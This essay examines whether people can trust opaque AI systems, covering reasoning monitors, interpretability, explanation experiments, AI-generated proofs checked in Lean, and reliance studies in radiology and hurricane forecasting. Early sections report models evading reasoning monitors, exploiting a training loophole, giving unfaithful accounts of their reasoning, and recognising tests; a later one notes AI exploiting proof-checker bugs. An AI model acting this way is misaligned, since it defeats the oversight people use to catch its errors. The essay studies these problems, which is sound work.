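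In response to such results, Google has a policy, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Gemini 4 Argon*, of not training directly against its monitors, the programs that scan a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. Google counts reading the reasoning among its most effective safety techniques, but Mowshowitz also reports that Argon can often get past such monitoring in tests, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. TNW (2026) reported that the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. In July 2025, about forty researchers from the leading labs and elsewhere had called this kind of monitoring a new and fragile opportunity, and asked developers to measure how well their models can be monitored and publish the results.

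Siegel and Turpin suggest training models to say when a cue in the prompt has influenced them. They did this before putting the models in the set-up that rewarded wrong answers. The models still learned to follow the cues, but they almost always said so, even with kinds of cue that the first training had not included. This is encouraging, but a planted cue is easy to name. It is less clear what a model could say about an influence that neither it nor its trainers have a word for, such as the nurses' phrase before anyone had noticed it.

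### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research examines the network itself, so it doesn't depend on the model's own account. One tool, the probe, is a small program that learns to recognise a pattern of activity inside the network. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's models, reports that a pattern labelled "desperation" grew stronger during training just before the model exploited a loophole, and faded once the exploit had worked. Such a probe could give a warning even when the written reasoning contains none. But people chose the label "desperation", and the commentary's comparison with emotional coping goes well beyond what a probe can establish. The pattern might accompany the exploit without causing it.

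To find what causes an output, researchers have to suppress or amplify part of the network and see whether the output changes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) combined such interventions with a map of the network's internal steps and found a case of an unfaithful explanation. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of internal steps estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. The model got the right answer, but when asked how, it described carrying the one, as children learn to at school, which is a valid way to add but not the one it had used.

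With the same tools, a team could test the suspicion about the nurses' phrase. It could find the part of the readmission network that responds to the phrase, switch it off and score the man again. If his predicted risk fell from 70 percent to 30 percent, the team would know that this part had mattered, but not whether other parts had mattered too. Anthropic's map captured only a fraction of the calculation even for short, simple prompts, and OpenAI's fully traced mechanism for matching quotation marks came from a network built to be easy to trace. As of late 2026, researchers can often use interpretability to show that a particular factor influenced an answer, and sometimes to catch a false explanation, but they can't yet fully explain why a large model reached a given diagnosis or rule out the influence of unwanted factors.

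Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at EPFL in Switzerland, warned in *Science* in 2026 that time to close this gap may be running out. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports their main reasons. AI systems increasingly design and refine other AI systems, in cycles that can outpace human understanding. AI agents that mostly communicate with each other may drift from language people can follow. Models may also learn to recognise tests and give the answers testers expect. Horvitz and West fear that people will depend on systems they "can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide", as quoted in the essay *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (2026).

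Horvitz and West argue that partial understanding is useful if it reveals a risk early enough for someone to act on it, so they don't ask for an understanding of every parameter. This fits the research so far, since a single confirmed bad influence is reason enough to stop and investigate. They also propose that systems used to help build other systems should produce explanations that people can examine. This remedy is harder to rely on because those explanations could be unfaithful too. If developers rewarded the explanations that examiners liked, they would recreate the conditions of Google's accident.

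### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Even if every reason the system gave were faithful, the doctor might still make no better decisions. Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations improve decisions in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Participants judged the tone of reviews or answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People with the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

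Later experiments have mostly found the same thing. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from a system that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw the system's separate conclusion from each source, and some saw written explanations. The advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two sources agreed, so agreement did not make it more likely to be correct. People who saw the sources agree still followed the advice more often, while seeing them disagree had no effect on how often people followed it. It is a little unfair to blame the participants for relying on agreement, since outside an experiment it usually is evidence that advice is correct. Still, the display failed to help them spot bad advice, which was its purpose.

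The written explanations made people's decisions more accurate, but Mishra and colleagues found that people accepted more advice overall and got no better at telling good advice from bad. Accepting more advice can raise accuracy by itself if the adviser is usually right. Suppose someone who cannot tell good advice from bad chooses between two answers 100 times, with an adviser that is right 75 percent of the time. If she follows it in 60 cases picked at random, she gets 55 right. If she follows it in 80 because of an explanation, she gets 65 right, but she also follows 20 pieces of wrong advice instead of 15. If the adviser were right less than half the time, the same explanation would lower her score.

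*AI Knows Best?* (2025) measured the harm more directly, by counting how often people were wrong when the AI was wrong. Participants, some of them tutors, made decisions about tutoring. In these cases, the tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time when the AI gave only its answer and 75 percent when it also gave written reasoning. For participants from an online recruitment site, the rate rose from about 76 to 80 percent. Written reasoning made people more likely to accept the AI's mistakes, while highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect.

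Readers often overlook what an argument leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and a short description of someone's behaviour, along with an AI's moral verdict and its reasoning. They had planted errors in some of the reasoning. Readers reported an error 69 percent of the time when the reasoning contradicted itself and 66 percent when it included an invented detail, but only 39 percent when it skipped an important step. Even 39 percent overstates how many noticed the gap, because 16 percent of readers reported an error in reasoning that had none. Confident wording made people less likely to notice errors, but it didn't increase the trust they reported in the system.

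Moral verdicts are a hard test because people can't look up the answer, but the result is still worrying given the research on faithfulness. Failing to mention the professor's hint or the shortcut is an omission that is harder to notice than a missing step, because the remaining argument may be complete and persuasive. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common error in reasoning that models produced without tampering.

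Expertise helps people resist an AI's mistakes, up to a point. Lack and colleagues describe experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which explanations made lay people more likely to accept the AI's mistakes, while experienced physicians resisted them better. But in another study they cite, some participants read explanations that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". This inference is hard to correct because it is reasonable when a system has an excellent record.

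Most exceptions involve explanations that a person can check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations stopped people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions, but only if they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Suppose the box on the discharge form reads "overall clinical picture suggests elevated risk". The doctor can only believe it or not. If it reads "nurse's note, 3 a.m.: left calf sore", she can examine the patient's calf without knowing whether the note raised the score.

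Lack and colleagues conclude that developers and hospitals should discourage people from asking models for reasons. The experiments support this for reasons that only argue for the answer. If people stopped asking for reasons of any kind, the doctor would also lose the nurse's note. A stronger objection to relying on checkable reasons is that people may not check them. Lack and colleagues cite a study of Google's AI-written search summaries in which fewer than 1 percent of searchers clicked through to a source. A hospital could require the doctor to record what she found when she examined the calf before the form lets her continue.

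### Readable models or tested ones?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that hospitals and courts should use models simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules or a points score, rather than opaque ones. She reasons that an explanation of an opaque model can't match it in every case, because if it did, people could use the explanation and throw the model away. So any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model, and the user won't know when. A readable model avoids this problem because people can read the model itself.

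Rudin argues that when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age, blood pressure or number of previous admissions, readable models are often about as accurate as unreadable ones, though most people assume they are less accurate.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a case from the 1990s that is probably the best evidence for using models people can understand. Researchers were training models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A model made of readable rules learned that asthma *lowers* the risk. This was true of the records, because doctors had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that acted on the rule would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions,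 but the team decided not to use it because it might have learned the same pattern, or others like it, without anyone being able to see them.

A bigger test on old records wouldn't have revealed the problem. The patients with asthma in those records had survived, so the rule would have kept scoring well. Someone had to read the rule and know enough medicine to find it absurd.

The philosopher Alex London disagrees in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies moods. As Lack and colleagues summarise his argument, the justification for giving a drug is good clinical evidence that it helps a given kind of patient in given circumstances, and the same should go for AI. Understanding can also mislead doctors. Irregular heartbeats can kill,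 so drugs that suppressed them seemed bound to save lives, and in the 1980s doctors gave them to many heart-attack patients. Then a trial found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

London requires more than a good score on old records, so the asthma case doesn't refute him. A trial that followed patients after the model's advice had changed their treatment could have exposed the rule, but only by sending people with asthma home. Someone who could read the model's rules could have removed it beforehand. The comparison with drugs has another weakness, because a retrained system may no longer behave like the one in the trial, while aspirin remains the same molecule.

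Knowing why something works is also useful beyond deciding whether to use it. The Institute for Futures Studies paper *AI's inherent incomprehensibility is a unique flaw* gives the example of scissors. A person who understands that they work by leverage can make a better pair with longer handles. Similarly, a readable model that predicts readmissions might also give a hospital ideas for preventing them, though the asthma rule shows that a readable pattern isn't necessarily a cause.

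Much of this dispute is about facts that a hospital could check for itself. It could start by building the best readable model possible from the same records and comparing it with the opaque one on new patients. If they do equally well, there is little reason to choose the opaque model. That may well happen when the records are a table of blood tests and ages. It is less likely for a system like NYUTron, which reads free-form notes, because no short list of rules covers everything a nurse might write. *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?* quotes Bryon Aragam, who thinks that researchers can build interpretability into even the largest networks from the beginning. If he is right, the choice may become less stark, but somebody would still have to show that doctors can use what such a network reveals.

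Suppose the readable model gets 880 of 1,000 patients right and the opaque one gets 900. The doctors would then have to make up the difference of 20 by reading the model. If they correct 30 of its mistakes and wrongly overrule it five times, they finish with 905 right, and Rudin's advice is better for this hospital. If they correct 15 and wrongly overrule it 10 times, they finish with 885, and the opaque model would have been better for patients. The experiments on explanations give some reason to expect the second result, since people are poor at spotting errors even when they can see the reasons. But most of those experiments gave people only a few minutes with an argument for one answer, whereas the specialists who found the asthma rule examined the model itself before it was put into use.

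A hospital could therefore run a trial with three groups of wards: one with only the opaque system's advice, one with the same advice and an explanation, and one with a readable model that its specialists have already reviewed and corrected. It would measure how patients fared under the final decisions, and how often doctors rejected wrong advice and accepted right advice. No such trial can settle whether the man with pneumonia is still owed an explanation if the opaque system performs best.

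## Is it enough to verify a result that nobody understands?

A hospital can measure how often its prediction system is right, but a doctor still can't be sure that it is right about a particular patient. Mathematicians can have a computer check an individual proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it, so they can know that a theorem is true before anyone understands why. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs of several famous theorems, and the proofs passed such checks. Mathematicians disagree about whether that is enough.

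### A proof with too many cases

The disagreement is older than today's AI. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border never match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by showing that there can't be a smallest map that needs five. They showed that such a map would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then confirmed, for each arrangement, that a map containing it needs five colours only if some smaller map does too. The smallest map that needs five colours therefore can't contain any of these arrangements, so no such map exists.

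People could follow this plan, but nobody could repeat all the computer's work by hand. Two years later, Haken told a congress that the computer could print the whole proof, perhaps on 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" (quoted in Gamburd, 2026, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*).

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that this made mathematics partly empirical. Mathematicians had accepted proofs because they could read them through and see that they worked. To believe this one, they also had to believe that a physical machine had run its program correctly, and their grounds for that came from experience. He imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon. Simon proves his first results in full, but later he announces results whose proofs are too long to write down, and the others start to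 accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought that people who cite a computer also appeal to an authority, though there is better evidence that the computer is reliable.

Tyler Burge replied in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) that people can need experience to learn a result even when experience isn't what justifies their belief in it. A mathematician needs her eyes to read a proof in a journal, but her eyesight isn't one of her reasons for believing the theorem. Burge held that people may accept an intelligible message from an apparently rational source unless they have reason to doubt it. He thought this could also apply to a computer's results, so someone who relies on them may still have ordinary, non-empirical mathematical knowledge.

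People have reason to doubt today's language models. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, the mathematician Terence Tao warns that AI is much better at sounding right than at being right. Burge's default doesn't help with a source like that, so a careful user needs evidence, as Tymoczko said. But human proofs need evidence too. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, the audience applauded, but a reviewer later found a serious flaw that took Wiles another year to fix.

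The dispute over the four-colour theorem faded as the evidence improved. Mathematicians published a simpler computer-assisted proof in 1997 and a fully machine-checked one in 2005. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Live Science that the original proof had upset people but the theorem is now in textbooks.

### How a proof checker works

To accept the proof of the four color theorem in 1976, readers had to trust programs that Appel and Haken had written for that one problem. A proof checker such as Lean instead uses the same small program, called the kernel, to check every theorem.

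Someone first defines an even number in Lean's language as a number *n* for which there is a whole number *k* such that *n* = *k* + *k*. They then write the formal statement that for all whole numbers *a* and *b*, if *a* and *b* are even, then *a* + *b* is even.

Since *a* is even, there is a *k* with *a* = *k* + *k*, and since *b* is even, there is an *m* with *b* = *m* + *m*. To show that *a* + *b* is even, the proof uses the number *k* + *m*. It must then show that (*k* + *k*) + (*m* + *m*) equals (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*), which follows from rules for reordering sums already proved in Lean's library. The kernel checks each step against its fixed rules of logic. If the proof had used *k* + *m* + 1 instead, the two sides would differ by two and the kernel would reject it.

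A proof with millions of steps works the same way. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that a proof that passes the kernel's check is guaranteed to establish its formal statement, and nobody has to read it. The track record of whoever wrote the proof therefore doesn't matter. If an AI model produces thousands of faulty arguments and one good one, the kernel will accept only the good one.

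Users still have to check that the proof is complete. People who write in Lean can fill a gap with the word "sorry" to come back to later, and the file will still run, with a warning. They can also add their own assumptions as axioms. *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026) describes a command that lists every axiom a theorem relies on. Usually the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms, one of which lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that its model Claude proved the theorem in about eleven days with only those three axioms and no "sorry".

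The kernel can also contain mistakes. In July 2026, a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous puzzle about sequences of whole numbers, passed both Lean and a second checker called Nanoda. Investigators soon found that it had passed only because of bugs in the checkers. A human author is very unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, but an AI system that tries thousands of arguments until one passes may well find it. Engineers can fix known bugs, and mathematicians can run important proofs through several checkers, though the Collatz case shows that two may not be enough. But a kernel is small enough for experts to read, unlike a network with billions of weights.

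### Did the computer prove the right theorem?

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than two. If someone forgets to exclude zero, 0<sup>3</sup> + 1<sup>3</sup> = 1<sup>3</sup> is a counterexample, and the kernel will accept a disproof of what was meant to be Fermat's theorem.

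Anyone would notice that mistake, but others are harder to see. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 in the counting numbers gives 0, and so, by convention, does dividing by zero. A formula can therefore look right to a mathematician but mean something else in Lean. A modern theorem may also depend on a long chain of definitions, and an error in any of them can change what the theorem means.

This was the main difficulty with Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, among others. Its predictions are extremely accurate, but nobody had shown that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved this for the "pure" theory, which leaves out matter. A committee of five physicists then checked whether the definitions in the Lean code matched the standard ones. The committee's paper,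 *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), explains that the first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

The committee could do this without fully understanding the proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the Lean code runs to about a million lines and the written version to 1,147 pages, which the committee members said they did not "claim to fully understand". But they had to know exactly what Yang–Mills theory is. A person can therefore certify an answer she couldn't have found and can't follow, but only if she understands the question.

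Peter Woit of Columbia University still objects, in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, that OpenAI exaggerated what it had proved. Yang–Mills is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes of a million dollars each in 2000. The official description of the problem excludes existence proofs that rely only on "compactness" and establish nothing further about the result. Roughly, such a proof builds better and better approximations and shows that some of them approach a limit, but not that they could approach only one. Woit and OpenAI disagree about whether the theorem answers the prize question, which no proof checker can settle. He doesn't claim to have found a gap in the proof itself.

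### When the written proof differs from the checked one

Most mathematicians will read a written proof, not a million lines of code, and the two may not match. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI proved a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It proved that, under these equations, a smooth fluid at rest can reach infinite speed in a finite time when pushed by a smooth outside force. OpenAI published a 166-page paper along with the Lean code, and the two did not match.

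Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two. They first showed how a mismatch can arise, using a faulty proof that *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factors the formula as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup>, which is −1 when *x* is 0, although the formula gives 1. When a user asked ChatGPT to put this proof into Lean, ChatGPT found the correct factors and returned a proof that Lean accepted. The user could easily have concluded that his own argument was right.

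They found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. One step in the paper bounds the size of one function using four more derivatives of another function than of the first. The closest result in the Lean code needs five more, which makes it weaker, and the code proves it differently. At another step, both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues don't say the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

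The mismatch is harmless to anyone who needs only the final theorem. But a mathematician who uses the four-derivative result can't rely on Lean's check, because Lean checked a weaker result. The paper has the same weakness as a chatbot's stated reasons, which can be persuasive without describing what produced the answer.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Specialists can still compare a particular paper with its code, as these three did.

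### What people did with the results

How quickly people come to understand a verified proof varies widely. On the same day as the Yang–Mills announcement, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which a solver sets switches on or off to make every condition in a list true, and each condition involves at most three switches. The hypothesis was that the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of switches. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

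The Navier–Stokes proof was much harder to understand. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. Two weeks after its release, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians accepted it as correct, largely because of the Lean code, but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't show which parts are important and which are routine. Reading the code instead is impractical, because it has 616,000 lines and would take about 43 forty-hour weeks at ten seconds a line.

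Proofs produced with AI aren't always this hard to understand. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had also used AI in their own work on Navier–Stokes. Gamburd says Buckmaster explained their main ideas to Tao in half an hour by phone.

People had understood some other enormous proofs before a computer checked them. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of a large family of mathematical symmetries. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's AI agents turned that proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. One person reading at the same ten seconds a line would need about 60 years of full-time work to finish.

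Buzzard told Live Science that in some papers each of 20 authors understands only their own part, and "that's fine". Hardwig made a similar point in discussing a team of physicists. But this argument doesn't cover a proof with parts that no person has ever understood, because it depends on specialists understanding each part, as they did with the classification.

### Is a checked proof finished?

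In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) argues that people shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He writes that "A proof that no human can properly explain should be viewed as incomplete", even if a computer has verified it. He divides solving a problem into stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and finally adding it to textbooks, often in a better form. AI has sped up finding and checking proofs so much that Tao expects them to accumulate faster than people can digest them.

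Better AI writing may not solve this. Tao observes that human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually carefully written lemma, and readers use these signs to tell where to slow down. A very polished proof can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks, because solving them is only a proxy for understanding. James Maynard of Oxford, who signed it, told NPR that getting an answer had never been the only aim with Navier–Stokes.

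The dispute intensified in November, when Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis (RH), a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach, that Claude supplied key steps, and that Alpöge admitted he did not yet fully understand the proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release the proof in that condition. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he defended Alpöge, writing, "Now the work on RH can begin." He compared Alpöge to someone who finds the right book in a library of every possible book and takes it off the shelf.

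Calegari has a good point, because others can use the result immediately. As Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes, many published results assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true. A proof establishes all of them at once, whether or not anyone can explain it. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis instead removed the support for results that had assumed it. Researchers would have little reason to go on assuming something false until they had a readable refutation.

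Tao calls an unexplained proof incomplete but not doubtful, and his rule is about what mathematicians should publish and reward. So someone can rely on the Riemann hypothesis today and still agree with him that the work on it isn't finished. The disagreement is about whether to release a checked proof before anyone can explain it. Releasing it lets others use the theorem and start simplifying the argument, as they did with the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But if the prestige goes to whoever releases a proof first, few people will want to spend a year explaining someone else's. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) also warns that universities and funders could conclude that they no longer need to pay for human understanding at all. Releasing proofs early but reserving credit for the people who later explain them would address much of this concern, though mathematicians would have to change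 how they award jobs and prizes.

Understanding also produces results that nobody had asked for. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes five mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, to look for large values of a quantity connected with the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. AlphaEvolve produced about 50 lines of code. When the mathematicians tried to work out what the code did, they noticed that it shrank to about five lines if the number of cards was a power of two. This led them to a structure, a many-dimensional cube, that mathematicians had overlooked for 50 years. They would have missed it if they had only checked the system's answers. Like the interpreters in Chiang's story, they learned from studying work they hadn't done, but the code they studied was short enough to analyze.

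### What makes a question checkable?

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case for relying on verification. The physicist Vishnu Jejjala, quoted in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, attributes the Yang–Mills result partly to a fixed target, written criteria, and a computer that could verify the answer line by line. People can also check a mathematical answer before they act on it, using only the definitions and axioms.

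| | Theorem | Forecast | Diagnosis | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can state exactly what a right answer would be | Yes | Usually | Often | Rarely |
| Rules can settle whether each step is valid | Yes | For the calculations | For some steps | For the calculations |
| The check needs no further facts about the world | Yes | No | No | No |
| People can check the answer before acting on it | Yes | No | Sometimes | Rarely |

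Suppose an AI forecasts on Wednesday that a river will rise above four metres at the town bridge by Friday. Anyone can check the forecast on Friday by reading the gauge, but the town has to decide on Wednesday whether to evacuate. Even if a computer confirmed every calculation in the forecast, it could still be wrong because a fallen tree had blocked the river upstream. *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (2026), a physics paper with its own Lean proofs, similarly warns that much more can go wrong in physics than a conclusion failing to follow from its assumptions. If the AI had given only a 70 percent chance of the river rising that high, even Friday's reading wouldn't show whether 70 percent was right. People would need a track record over many forecasts to judge that.

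A diagnosis is sometimes easier to check in time. If the system had suggested that the man with pneumonia had a clot in his leg, the doctor could have ordered an ultrasound that afternoon. But scans can miss clots, and some illnesses have no decisive test. A diagnosis of depression, for example, depends on a clinician's judgment of what the patient reports. The system's actual output was a high risk of returning to the hospital within thirty days, which the doctor could have checked only by sending the man home and waiting.

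Policies are the hardest to check. Suppose an AI recommends that the hospital stop discharging patients at weekends. Readmissions might fall while the wards fill up and surgeons cancel operations, and people will disagree about how many cancelled operations one avoided readmission is worth. The hospital also can't run the same year both with and without the policy. It could get some evidence about the effects by trying the policy on only some wards, but a full ward in one group may delay patients in the other. A proof checker could confirm that the budget for the change adds up, but it couldn't establish that the change is worth making.

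## What has happened where people rely on opaque systems?

Outside mathematics, people usually have to act on a system's answer before anyone can check it, so they have to decide each time whether to believe it. Experiments suggest that people are poor at this, accepting some wrong answers and rejecting some correct ones.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Radiologists grade mammograms on a scale called BI-RADS, which helps doctors decide what to do next. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

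When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20 percent correctly, those with moderate experience 25 percent and the most experienced 46 percent. The last figure comes from only five radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher.

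The least experienced radiologists accepted most of the system's bad advice and didn't follow about a fifth of its good advice. At the rates above, they got about 25 of the last 40 mammograms right. They would have got 28 right if they had copied every suggestion, including the planted errors.

The experiment compared right advice with wrong advice but didn't test the radiologists without advice, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 they would have got right alone. Most hospitals also wouldn't accept a system that is wrong 30 percent of the time. If it were wrong 5 percent of the time and the radiologists behaved the same way, the least experienced would get about 77 percent right overall instead of 62 percent. But they might check less carefully if errors were rarer.

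Experience may protect people better against some errors than others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI marked bulges that weren't there, inexperienced readers rated 23 percent of scans unremarkable, down from 63 percent, while very experienced readers stayed at 63 percent. An expert can look at a false alarm and dismiss it, but a missed finding gives them no mark to check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists in one study detected 71 percent of cancers but only 39 percent of those the AI had missed. Eye tracking showed that they also looked less at those cases.

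*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people also reject good advice. Across five studies, participants watched forecasts being made by an algorithm, a human, both or neither. They then chose whether their reward would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's. People who had seen the algorithm forecast were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in it faster than in a human who made the same mistake. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly.

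These findings are compatible with the mammography results. Dietvorst's participants saw the algorithm's forecasts turn out wrong, whereas the radiologists saw a plausible grade on a difficult image and had no sign that it was wrong. People may rely too much on a system when its errors are hidden and too little once they see them. If so, a hospital that publishes its system's mistakes could lead doctors to stop using a good system. Publishing the doctors' own mistakes as well might not help much, because some of Dietvorst's participants had seen that comparison.

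### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This comparison is so demanding that the earlier hospital example, in which the doctor followed the system in only half of their disagreements, would count as a loss, even though she was right about more patients than she would have been alone.

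Combinations of people and AI did better on tasks where people already outperformed the AI, and on tasks that involved creating something, according to MIT Sloan's account of the research. The pattern makes sense for decisions, because someone who is better at a task than the AI is more likely to recognise its mistakes. It also suggests that adding a person's judgment will help less often as AI improves, unless the person has information the system lacks.

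Those experiments are old by the standards of AI, and there is little newer evidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on doctors who use AI and included only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent, those without it scored 74 percent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial shows that doctors can have access to a more accurate system and gain almost nothing from it. It can't show how well doctors work with current models, which are several generations ahead of GPT-4. Sánchez also describes a trial in which physicians trained to use AI still followed its wrong advice.

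AI has done much better in breast cancer screening. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the standard procedure, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to reading with AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and had 44 percent less reading to do.

Some cancers found by screening might never have caused harm, so finding more isn't necessarily an improvement. The researchers therefore also counted the cancers that came to light between screenings, which include those the first screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that the new procedure was no worse. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or test the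 AI alone.

MASAI doesn't contradict Dratsch's experiment. Some radiologists in the trial may well have accepted a wrong reading because of the AI, but the trial measured the overall effect on patients, and the gains were larger than the losses. Few uses of AI get a test like this. In most, people have to learn from experience, which they can do only if they find out about the system's errors.

### Hurricanes

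The US National Hurricane Center relies on a Google DeepMind model whose reasons its forecasters can't follow, and this has worked well. The model learned patterns from records of past weather, while conventional models solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry says that nobody knows why such models get a forecast right or wrong. Brian McNoldy, a researcher at the University of Miami, says this makes forecasters "a little uncomfortable".

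The center tested AI models before using them for real forecasts, according to WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026). It started using them in June 2025, and in 2026 it added DeepMind's model to some of the blends of models its forecasters consult. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Through September 6, 2026, the model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30 percent at five days, according to Lowry in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

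Forecasters who could see DeepMind's prediction still did worse than the model alone, as one would expect from Vaccaro and colleagues' work. But forecasters deliberately give up some accuracy, because a model's predicted path can swing back and forth every six hours and a county can't call and cancel an evacuation that often. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors overall, but its predicted path jumped around while the official forecast moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner.

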